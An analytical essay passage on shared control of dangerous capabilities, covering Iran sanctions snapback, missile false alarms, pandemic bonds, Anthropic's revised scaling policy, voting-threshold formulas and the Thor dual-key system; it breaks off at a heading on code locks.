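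No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the treaty but has not asked for an inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the government that requested the inspection is embarrassed, may have revealed how its spies chose the site, and can expect a demand to inspect one of its own laboratories. The drafters made it very hard for the council to block an inspection, but they could not make any member request one. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some members from cheating, though it evidently did not persuade Assad's Syria to declare everything.

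The reverse vote has a much longer record in trade disputes. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing country could block a ruling against it. Since 1995, a ruling at the World Trade Organization has taken effect unless all the members, including the winner, agree to reject it, which has never happened. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to new ones, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear a case. The appeal court now has no judges, so a losing country can avoid a final ruling by appealing. The sanctions on Iran had much the same problem.

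### How the sanctions on Iran came back

Resolution 2231 also combined a complaint with a reverse vote, in the procedure that diplomats call snapback. After a complaint, as Mishra, in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, explains, the Council had thirty days to vote on a draft that would continue the relief from sanctions, and the old sanctions returned if the draft failed. If no member proposed a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to. The Council's ordinary voting rule applied, but to the opposite question:

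| | Ordinary sanctions resolution | Vote under Resolution 2231 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes and no veto | sanctions begin | relief continues |
| One veto | no sanctions | sanctions return |

A permanent member could therefore lodge a complaint and ensure it succeeded. Germany could complain too, but if the draft had enough votes to pass, Germany needed a permanent member to veto it.

The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2020, two years after it had left the nuclear agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia objected that a country that had stopped taking part in the agreement could not use the mechanism. The Security Council's president agreed, and no draft resolution came to a vote. The United States still announced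 on 19 September 2020 that the sanctions had returned. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that the matter was too uncertain for him to proceed, so the UN did not restore its sanctions committee or its list of targets. The Biden administration reversed the American position in February 2021.

Even an automatic rule needs somebody to accept that the triggering event has happened. The American lawyers had a case, since Resolution 2231 still listed the United States among the participants, but the resolution appointed nobody to decide whether a complaint was valid. That depended on what the Council's president and the UN's staff were prepared to do.

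France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, lodged their own complaint on 28 August 2025. They told the Council that they were "each acting individually in our national capacity" (E3, 2025), presumably so that a legal flaw in one government's position would not invalidate the other two. They said in a statement published that day by the German Federal Foreign Office that Iran had more than nine "significant quantities" of highly enriched uranium, each roughly enough for a bomb, and that inspectors could not account for it. The procedure took thirty days and the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October, so the E3 had three weeks left in which to use it.

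The two sides spent the thirty days negotiating. The E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with the question of its uranium (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* describes Iran's counter-offer. Iran would start removing uranium from the bombed sites once the United States had promised not to attack again. After the removal, the Council would have to lift all its sanctions and abolish the mechanism before Iran began diluting the uranium. European diplomats did not consider the offer serious. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he had made progress with France but that France could not get American approval.

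Bargaining continued under the trigger, but Iran had to satisfy different countries. A Russian or Chinese veto was enough to block ordinary sanctions, while blocking snapback required nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, including the three most hostile to Iran.

On 19 September 2025 the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to give diplomats more time. The vote was again four to nine with two abstentions. Some of the nine had more reservations about timing than about relief. The United Nations'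 *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes Sierra Leone's delegate asking for "concrete and timebound steps", and Slovenia wanted any extension to carry precise conditions.

The first draft received four votes, five short of passing, so it would have failed even without what Axios describes as an effective veto by the United States, Britain and France. Nine members voted against it, as many as a new sanctions resolution would have needed in favor. Russia and China would have vetoed such a resolution, so the trigger allowed the majority to prevail over two permanent members. But the rule could also have defeated a majority, since the sanctions would have returned even if fourteen members had wanted relief and the United States alone had voted no.

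### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September 2025. Russia's delegate had told the Council the day before that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

Russia, China and Iran set out their objections in a joint letter on 18 October. They argued that the E3 had stopped keeping their own side of the nuclear agreement, so could not complain, and had not exhausted the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. They added that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's business with Iran had ended.

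The first objection resembles the one the E3 raised against the United States in 2020. The E3 had never left the agreement, but in October 2023 they kept in place some sanctions they were due to lift, citing Iran's breaches. They began the dispute procedure in January 2020, and the two sides disagree about whether they finished it. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) points out that paragraph 11 of the resolution mentions only the notification and the thirty days, while the fuller procedure is in the agreement annexed to it. The claim about expiry depends on the other two objections, because a valid complaint would have restored the sanctions three weeks before the resolution expired.

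The wording favours the E3, since the trigger in paragraph 11 depends only on what the complaining state believes. But no court has ruled on the matter, and each side has continued to act on its own reading.

The UN's staff treated the complaint as valid this time and republished the sanctions list on 28 September. The European Union adopted the necessary regulations the same day, according to Iran Watch (2025), an American research project. The restored measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Iran suspended an arrangement to resume inspections that it had signed less than three weeks earlier. The trigger was probably not the only reason, since Iran had already restricted inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked it that June.

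Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could stop the Council from policing them. They objected whenever the Council met on the subject, but the objections failed because agenda votes are procedural and cannot be vetoed. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) records that the Council voted eleven to two to go ahead in March, June and July 2026, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining each time. But the sanctions committee had no chair and could do no work, and in April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight experts proposed for the monitoring panel, The National reported. These appointments require consensus, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026), so the panel had no members when the two governments vetoed its renewal that September. The committee still exists because its mandate has no end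 date.

In June, Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions until the members agreed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. By 1 October, the United States was seeking a monitoring body outside the Council, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. On 2 December, Iran wrote to the Secretary-General again to deny that the resolution had any legal effect, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

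The American government says that Russia has broken the arms restrictions by buying Iranian missiles and, in January 2026, by supplying Iran with attack helicopters. VOA, the American state broadcaster, published these claims, and there is no UN panel to investigate them. Even if they are true, the dispute over the sanctions' validity may not have caused the breaches. *Snapback*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, calls the Russian and Chinese denial a "new low" for the legitimacy of UN sanctions but adds that compliance with the sanctions on Iran and North Korea was always spotty.

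The trigger also failed to deter Iran. It had been available since the agreement took effect in January 2016, yet by July 2019 Iran was exceeding the agreed limits. The United States had reimposed its own sanctions the year before, so Iran had already lost much of what the agreement gave it and had less to lose if UN sanctions returned. Nobody can say how far the restored sanctions have slowed Iran's nuclear programme, because inspectors lost access to the bombed sites in June 2025 and, after further attacks in February 2026, to nearly everything else.

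### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Diplomats were still arguing a year later about whether the Iranian trigger had gone off. Missile-warning systems have only minutes to detect an attack, and their errors are the best evidence on triggers that depend on a sensor. None of the systems below could launch weapons by itself.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test simulating such an attack had got into the live computer system. Officers checked the raw reports from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's nuclear-war command aircraft had taken off without him.

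A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the next false alarm, on 3 June 1980. The warning centre continually sent test messages to other command posts, with zeros in the space for the number of incoming missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors were not detecting any missiles. The fault caused another false alarm on 6 June, before technicians had found it.

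Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false warning. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar could not yet check the warning, because any missiles would still have been below its horizon. He later said he had been about half sure. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radar whatever he told them, so we cannot say that he alone prevented a war.

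In the two American cases, people had a second source of evidence and time to check it. Petrov had to rely mostly on his own judgement of how a war would start. Such judgement is much weaker protection, because an officer with a different view of American strategy might have reported an attack.

Some parts of the American response, such as starting the bombers' engines, followed the alarms immediately. These steps were easy to reverse, so acting on an error did limited harm, although Soviet commanders could have misread them. An owner can let an alarm start such preparations and still require a human decision before anyone fires.

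An investigation for Congress by US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that such alarms had required officers to consider whether an attack was under way 147 times in eighteen months, or about twice a week. No nuclear attack has ever followed a warning, so the record cannot show how often human checks would delay a needed response.

### An hourly check

Suppose the five owners connect their weapon to a sensor that checks for an attack every hour, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. That sounds safe. But a year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

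1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 8%.

Over ten years, the risk of a false alarm is 58%. To reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000 a year, the owners would need a sensor that misfires about once in nine million checks. They could not confirm this rate just by watching the sensor, because they would expect to wait a thousand years for its first false alarm.

The owners could require two independent sensors to agree before the trigger fires. If each sensor checks once an hour and misfires once in 100,000 checks, both will misfire in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, which is less than one chance in a million per year. But if each sensor catches 80% of real attacks, both will catch only 64%. The sensors must also fail for different reasons. In 1979 several command posts showed the same false attack because they were all receiving the same bad data.

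A human check works similarly. If an officer recognises 99 of every 100 false alarms, the annual risk with one sensor falls from 8% to about 0.09%. If the officer also wrongly dismisses one real attack in twenty, the system responds to 76% of real attacks instead of 80%. That is a smaller loss than with a second sensor, as long as the officer has time to look. But an officer who sees two false alarms a week may become too ready to dismiss the next alarm.

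### Insurance that paid late

Owners who fear false alarms may write conditions so strict that the trigger does not work when they need it. The World Bank did this with its pandemic insurance. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged further contracts worth $105 million. Investors received interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. Bank officials believed that such a scheme could have released $100 million for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa by July 2014, about three months before money on that scale arrived.

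One condition for an Ebola payout was that at least twenty people had died in a second country. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but very few of them abroad, so the insurance paid nothing. The scheme's smaller cash fund, which a committee could spend at its discretion, did pay.

For a coronavirus to trigger the payment, twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases in the covered countries had to still be growing. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the company that checked the conditions did not confirm that the outbreak had met them until mid-April. The payment of about $196 million went to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

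Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, had already criticised the design in 2019 because money does the most good early in an outbreak, before many people have died. The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and dropped plans for a successor. The conditions were strict because investors wanted rules that nobody could dispute or bend, and counts of deaths and weeks are easier to verify than a doctor's suspicion that an outbreak is about to spread.

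### A trigger that its owner could rewrite

The World Bank's contract with the investors prevented it from relaxing those conditions halfway through. Russia and China could not postpone snapback without winning a vote in the Council. AI companies, however, can change the triggers they have written for themselves without outside approval.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place, Anthropic would pause. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a similar promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

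Anthropic's trigger did have an effect in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the level that required stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons, so it applied them before release. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company did not need to pause.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding.

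In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. When it announced the change, the company also said that it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act and had become more concerned with competitiveness. It added that some of the security measures the old policy would eventually have required might be impossible for one company without government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models.

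The point about competitors is serious, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole loss and may not reduce the danger much. The difficulty with the tests is also real and affects any trigger that depends on measuring a capability. But Anthropic had foreseen the problem of competitors, and an earlier version of the policy already allowed it to relax the required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones. The new version goes further, and Anthropic adopted it when competition was increasing what it would lose by pausing. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the company corrected a mistake or abandoned a promise that had become inconvenient.

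Anthropic could make the change with its board's approval, after consulting a trust it had set up to represent the public interest. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and justify any material change within thirty days, but it does not stop them from weakening a pledge. Joint owners could make their trigger harder to change by requiring a qualified majority or unanimous agreement, but this would also make it harder to fix a bad trigger, such as one that pays out only after twelve weeks.

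## Which mistake costs more, and what threshold follows

People who want a veto mostly fear wrongful use, while those who want an automatic trigger mostly fear a failure to act. Economists have worked out how to derive a voting threshold from such fears, but the result depends on what they assume about the voters.

### The harm others can do, and the cost of agreeing with them

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a group whose decisions bind him. This person weighs two costs similar to those Posner and Sykes distinguish. One is the harm from other people's decisions, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. These are highest if any single member can act for the whole group. In their example, any resident of a town can order repairs to his own street and all the taxpayers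 share the bill, so the town spends far too much on streets. Under unanimity, external costs are zero because each member can veto anything that would hurt him.

Decision costs rise slowly as the required share of votes grows, then steeply near unanimity, where each member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that never happen, and think the total might approach infinity in a large group.

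The best rule has the lowest sum of external costs and decision costs. Suppose one of the five owners puts its external costs at 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 for thresholds from 1 of 5 to 5 of 5, and its decision costs at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12. The totals are 10, 7, 5, 6 and 12, so it prefers 3 of 5. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, because neither cost has to change sharply at the halfway point. They expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could hurt them badly, such as confiscating property, and looser ones for ordinary public services. Their analysis, like Maggi and Morelli's, fails if members can predict a permanent bloc that is already dominant.

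In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock treat decision-making costs as the only economic reason to accept less than unanimity. That makes sense if members know what they want and only have to bargain over it, but a group that can be wrong about the facts has a second reason. The five owners are trying to find out whether a factory makes weapons. Even if they could vote instantly and without effort, requiring unanimity would miss two of every three real weapons plants, because at least one owner usually misjudges the evidence.

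### A formula for the threshold

Let m be the miss rate, the chance that an owner votes no on a real threat, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that it votes yes on a false report. For the five owners, m is 0.2 and f is 0.1. A single number, Λ (the Greek capital lambda), captures the costs. It is the expected cost of always acting divided by the expected cost of never acting:

Λ = (share of reports that are false × cost of wrongful use) ÷ (share that are real × cost of failure to act).

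If the two mistakes are equally bad, Λ is 1 when half the reports are real and 99 when only one in a hundred is.

An owner is eight times as likely to vote yes on a real threat as on a false report (0.8 against 0.1), and 4.5 times as likely to vote no on a false report as on a real threat (0.9 against 0.2). Three yes votes and two no votes therefore favour a real threat by 8³ ÷ 4.5², or about 25 to 1. The owners should act if this figure is at least Λ. Taking logarithms and solving for the number of yes votes gives

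k* = [ln Λ + n ln((1 − f)/m)] / ln[(1 − f)(1 − m)/(f m)], rounded up.

The term n ln((1 − f)/m) is the strength of the evidence against a threat when all n owners vote no, and the yes votes have to outweigh it. Adding ln Λ raises the threshold if always acting would lead to greater losses than never acting, and lowers it in the opposite case. The denominator is the amount the evidence shifts when one owner switches from no to yes. Here it is ln 36, so each switch multiplies the odds of a real threat by 36.

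When Λ is 1, the formula gives 2.10, so the group should require three votes. It gives 3.38 when Λ is 100, which means four votes, and 4.03 when Λ is 1,000, which means all five. When Λ is 1/1,000 it gives 0.17, and one vote is enough. The full ranges are:

| Λ | Best rule for the five owners |
|---|---|
| below 1/1,845 | strike on every report, without a vote |
| 1/1,845 to 1/51 | 1 of 5 |
| 1/51 to 0.70 | 2 of 5 |
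| 0.70 to 25 | 3 of 5 |
| 25 to 910 | 4 of 5 |
| 910 to 32,768 | 5 of 5 |
| above 32,768 | never strike |

Several economists developed this result. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush 1982) studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush 1984) derived the best qualified majority from the members' ability, the group's size and its initial bias towards the status quo. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan 1997) generalised the earlier work. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich 2002) gives a version for members of unequal ability, and the formula above is the special case in which all members are equally able.

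Every threshold is therefore right for some ratio of costs, but the best rule helps much more at some ratios than at others. When Λ is 1, the 3-of-5 rule cuts the expected loss to 7% of what the owners would suffer if they never acted, whereas unanimity only cuts it to 67%. When Λ is 1,000, unanimity is the best rule but still leaves 68% of the loss, so owners who believe Λ is that high have little to gain from the weapon under any rule. The 3-of-5 rule would make their expected loss more than eight times as large as if they never acted.

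Unanimity also becomes harder to justify as the group grows. With fifteen members of the same ability and Λ at 1,000, the formula gives nine votes, which is also the Security Council's threshold. Requiring all fifteen would make sense only if Λ were close to a trillion. So the great harm of wrongful use is not enough to justify unanimity in a large body. Its defenders have to argue that the members are not independent, honest judges.

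### Owners who are wrong together

With a single shared satellite feed, unanimity's false-alarm rate returns to 10%. Even if the owners copy the same reading on only one report in ten and judge independently on the rest, the rate is 1%, a thousand times the original figure.

Five yes votes now favour a real threat by only about 37 to 1, instead of 32,768 to 1. Four yes votes and one no still favour it by 910 to 1, because owners who disagree cannot all have copied the same reading. If Λ were 100, they should strike on a vote of four to one but not five to none. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, find that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence in their model too, if members share errors more strongly on bad proposals than on good ones. A sensible founding agreement could require a yes vote from at least one owner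 with its own source of evidence, but it would not require a dissenting vote.

Li and Hai measured shared errors by collecting 174,384 votes from 28 language models on statements, mathematical solutions and computer programs whose correctness was known. When the same model judged an item several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated. The errors of openly available models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6. If each member is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 means that a majority vote among infinitely many members would still be wrong about 14% of the time, against 20% for one member. The result shows that having different makers does not by itself make judges independent, though governments' errors may be more or less closely linked than those of language models.

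### When owners vote strategically

The formula also assumes that owners vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that a unanimity rule gives jurors a reason not to, and the argument applies to the five owners too.

Under unanimity, an owner's vote changes the result only if the other four all vote yes. An owner that saw no sign of weapons should therefore decide as if the other four had seen some. Four honest yes votes, combined with its own contrary evidence, favour a real plant by 910 to 1, so if Λ is less than 910 it should vote yes anyway. But if every owner reasons like this, a yes vote becomes much weaker evidence of a plant.

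If Λ = 1 and all five owners use the same strategy, then in equilibrium each doubtful owner votes yes 59% of the time. Under unanimity, the group then strikes 65% of real plants and 9.9% of innocent factories. With honest votes under a 3-of-5 rule, it would strike 94% and 0.9%, so unanimity is worse on both counts. Increasing the number of owners to twelve would raise the share of innocent factories struck under unanimity to 12.6%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise find that a larger jury may convict more innocent people under unanimity.

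This counts against unanimity only where the costs don't justify requiring it. If Λ is 1,000, four yes votes are not enough to justify a strike, and a doubtful owner does best to vote no. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove more generally that, when votes count equally, honest voting is rational only if the threshold is the best one available. If the threshold is wrong, an owner can improve the result by voting against its own evidence, but the result may get worse if all the owners do this.

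*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) objects that real jurors can talk before they vote, and that a split jury may lead to a new trial rather than an acquittal. If either is true, jurors may have no reason to vote strategically, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. The objection also applies to joint owners, because diplomats talk before they vote, often for weeks. Talking helps less if the owners don't trust one another's intelligence reports.

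*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), which tested groups of three and six people with and without discussion, partly supports each side. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information suggested innocence. But unanimity still produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, contrary to the theory. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people vote strategically than that this leads to more wrongful convictions under unanimity.

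### Votes that carry no information

In Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's version of the formula, the weight of each member's vote depends on the member's accuracy. An owner that always votes yes because it wants the sixth country bombed has a weight of zero, since its vote would be the same whatever the facts. The other owners should ignore that vote and apply the formula to the remaining four. An unusually good judge, which misses 5% of real threats and believes 1% of false reports, would deserve about twice the weight of an ordinary owner. Accuracy is a better reason for weighted voting than the size of an owner's investment, but few governments would accept a published ranking of their judgement.

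Even honest votes don't show how sure each owner is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that a member who is 51% sure casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure. Suppose real and false reports are equally common, Λ is 1, and the owners have independent evidence. Three owners put the chance that the plant is real at 51%, and the other two put it at 1%. A majority votes to strike. If the owners multiplied their odds together instead, the odds against the plant being real would be about 8,700 to 1.

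Ben-Yashar and Danziger show that pooling probabilities in this way generally does better than any vote. Owners who share a goal have no reason to lie about their estimates. But if their interests conflict, one owner can outweigh all the others by claiming to be almost certain. A yes-or-no vote limits how much one dishonest owner can distort the result.

### The most optimistic owner

Sometimes each owner can act alone, without anyone's permission. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such a group acts too often even if every member wants only the common good. The action happens if any member thinks it worthwhile, so the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

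In the model, each member estimates an action's value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, one member acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. Even if no member is reckless or biased, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four members and 58% with five.

Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. They also cite the magazine *The Progressive*, though they are less sure that this case turned out badly. The magazine's staff figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and published it in the late 1970s, after four governments had each kept the mechanism secret.

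The same problem occurs in reverse when any member can stop an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. The Security Council veto is an imperfect example, since many vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistaken estimates of the common good.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members can share their evidence before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can ask what it should believe if it is the only one in favour, and require a higher estimated value before acting. They can also agree to follow a majority vote. In the model with five members, majority voting does almost as well as knowing the true value.

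One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them probably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but they accept that acting alone may have done good overall in the past, when other pressures made people too deferential.

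Under the threshold formula, letting any one of the five owners of a dangerous weapon act alone is right only if Λ is below 1/51, which means that the losses from always acting would be less than about a fiftieth of the losses from never acting. That might be true of an asteroid warning if the response were cheap and harmless, but it seems unlikely for a bombing raid.

### What waiting costs

The formula leaves out the time it takes to vote. An automatic trigger avoids that delay, but if its sensor is only as accurate as one owner, it makes more mistakes than a majority vote of five owners.

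The choice between the automatic trigger and a vote depends on Λ and on how often the vote would come too late. When Λ is 1, the trigger does better than a 3-of-5 vote if the delay would make the response useless against more than a quarter of the real threats that the vote would catch. When Λ is 5, that share must exceed 64%. When Λ is above 8, the owners would do better never to act than to act on this sensor alone, however slow the vote is.

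An automatic trigger is therefore a good rule when delay does great harm and a false alarm does little. Starting an inspection or closing a valve may meet both conditions. A missile attack does not, because although delay is more harmful there than in almost any other case, responding to a false alarm would also do great harm.

### Evidence that would fix the ratio

To estimate Λ, the owners need to know how many reports are real and how much harm each mistake does. That harm is the difference between the outcomes of acting and not acting, as in Ben-Yashar and Danziger's version of the ratio. Suppose a real weapons plant, left alone, has a 10% chance of leading to 100,000 deaths, or 10,000 expected deaths. Bombing it kills 500 workers, so failing to act causes a net 9,500 expected deaths. Bombing an innocent factory also kills 500 and has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100,000,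 so wrongful use causes 1,500 expected deaths.

If one report in ten is real, Λ is 1.4 and the best rule is 3 of 5. If one in a thousand is real, Λ is 158 and the best rule is 4 of 5. If, in addition, a mistaken strike has a 10% rather than a 1% chance of starting a war, Λ is about 1,100 and the best rule is unanimity. The share of reports that are real matters as much as the harms, although people arguing about vetoes and triggers tend to focus on the harms.

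Owners could estimate that share from past reports if they investigated every report afterwards, including those they rejected. They could measure their error rates by judging old or simulated cases whose answers only the organisers know. Li and Hai used this method for language models, estimating error rates and correlations from half of the test items and checking the predictions on the other half. Choosing a threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake was, instead of always using a majority, reduced the average loss by about 13%. Allowing for shared errors brought the total reduction to about 16%. Such tests would also show whether two owners with separate intelligence services make their mistakes independently.

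The owners do not need an exact figure for Λ, because most of the thresholds are best over a 36-fold range. If they can agree only that Λ lies between 30 and 900, four of five is still the right rule. Li and Hai suggest calculating each threshold's expected loss at every plausible value of Λ and seeing which stays lowest. If the owners' estimates fall in ranges that favor different thresholds, they may disagree about facts, which test cases can help settle, or about whose deaths and losses count for more, which test cases cannot settle.

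The threshold Λ is hardest to set for rare catastrophes. None of the 147 American missile alarms that Hart and Goldwater counted was real. Even if the alarms were comparable and independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2% of such alarms are real. Λ would then be at least 49 times the harm of wrongful use divided by the harm of failing to act. It could be far higher, because the record is also consistent with one real alarm in a thousand or one in a million.

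## Whether a vote can bind an owner able to seize the capability

The thresholds worked out so far assume that owners who lose a vote accept the result. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two votes to strike are not enough to use the weapon. But the weapon has to be on somebody's territory, and if the host is one of the two owners that voted to strike, it can send soldiers to seize the weapon and strike anyway.

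The five owners have legal control, the right under their agreement to decide. The host may have physical control, the ability to make the weapon fire or keep it from firing. A voting rule will not stop a government that is ready to break the founding agreement. Acheson had this gap between legal and physical control in mind in 1946 when he called talk of enforcement "paper talk".

His consultants, Barnard and colleagues, had met the same difficulty. They noted that much of the work of producing atomic energy is the same for electricity and for bombs. If governments ran the plants themselves and only promised not to make bombs, they could rely only on each other's "pledged word". The consultants, and later the designers of weapons and codes, therefore looked for ways to build the rule into the capability itself.

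### Plants spread for balance

Barnard and colleagues wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants, but they did not think it could defend them, because a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host's army. They proposed that the authority spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs, and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage".

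They also wanted seizure to be slow. The authority would keep its stockpiles small and, where it could, denature the nuclear fuel by mixing in material that makes the fuel unusable in a bomb until someone removes that material. They estimated that a government would need at least a year after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. National governments would run some safer power reactors under licence. The full text, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), estimates that making a few bombs from fuel diverted from one of these reactors would take two or three years.

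This was a serious answer to the problem of seizure, but it had weaknesses. It would have protected countries with plants much better than countries without them, which would have had to rely on a friendly host. Two hosts that suspected each other would also have had a reason to seize their plants first, since starting a month earlier would mean having bombs about a month earlier. Denaturing also proved less effective for plutonium than the consultants hoped. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made from what it classed as reactor-grade plutonium.

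The balance would also have been missing at the start, because existing plants would have stayed in the United States while the authority built others abroad. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during this period, a conclusion Soviet readers could also draw.

No government ever tried the scheme, but events in North Korea later tested the idea that a clear warning gives others time to act. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, and expelled the inspectors. The Agency's Board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council adopted no resolution against North Korea until July 2006, after the country had tested missiles, and the first nuclear test followed that October. Other governments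 had nearly four years' warning and spent much of it negotiating. They had good reasons to avoid a war, including the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul, and no voting rule would have made those reasons weaker.

### Two keys for sixty missiles

Another approach is to make the weapon useless without the other owner's help. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States stationed sixty Thor missiles in eastern England. British crews operated the missiles, but the warheads stayed under American control because of the McMahon Act, an American law on atomic secrets, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

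The two governments agreed that any launch would be a joint decision and built this requirement into the equipment. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). Each officer received orders through his own country's chain of command. In the terms used for the five owners, this was a 2-of-2 rule, and either government could block a launch by leaving its key unturned.

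The first plan was to keep the warheads in storage, which would have strengthened the American veto. But getting a missile ready would have taken 24 hours if its warhead was at one of the main Thor bases and 57 hours if it was at Lakenheath, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the warheads were fitted to the missiles in May 1960. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, was warned that his country's "exclusive custody" now amounted to holding one of two keys.

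The agreement gave both countries the same veto, but the British one was more secure because Britain had more people on the base. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole, and engineers then had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that working out how to get round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find faults. Twigge and Scott think British crews could possibly have armed their missiles without American consent, but they consider it virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch.

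The two keys worked only on Thor missiles. If either country had refused to launch them, the other could still have used its own weapons. The United States had bombers and long-range missiles, and Britain had bombers that carried British bombs.

### Locks that need a code

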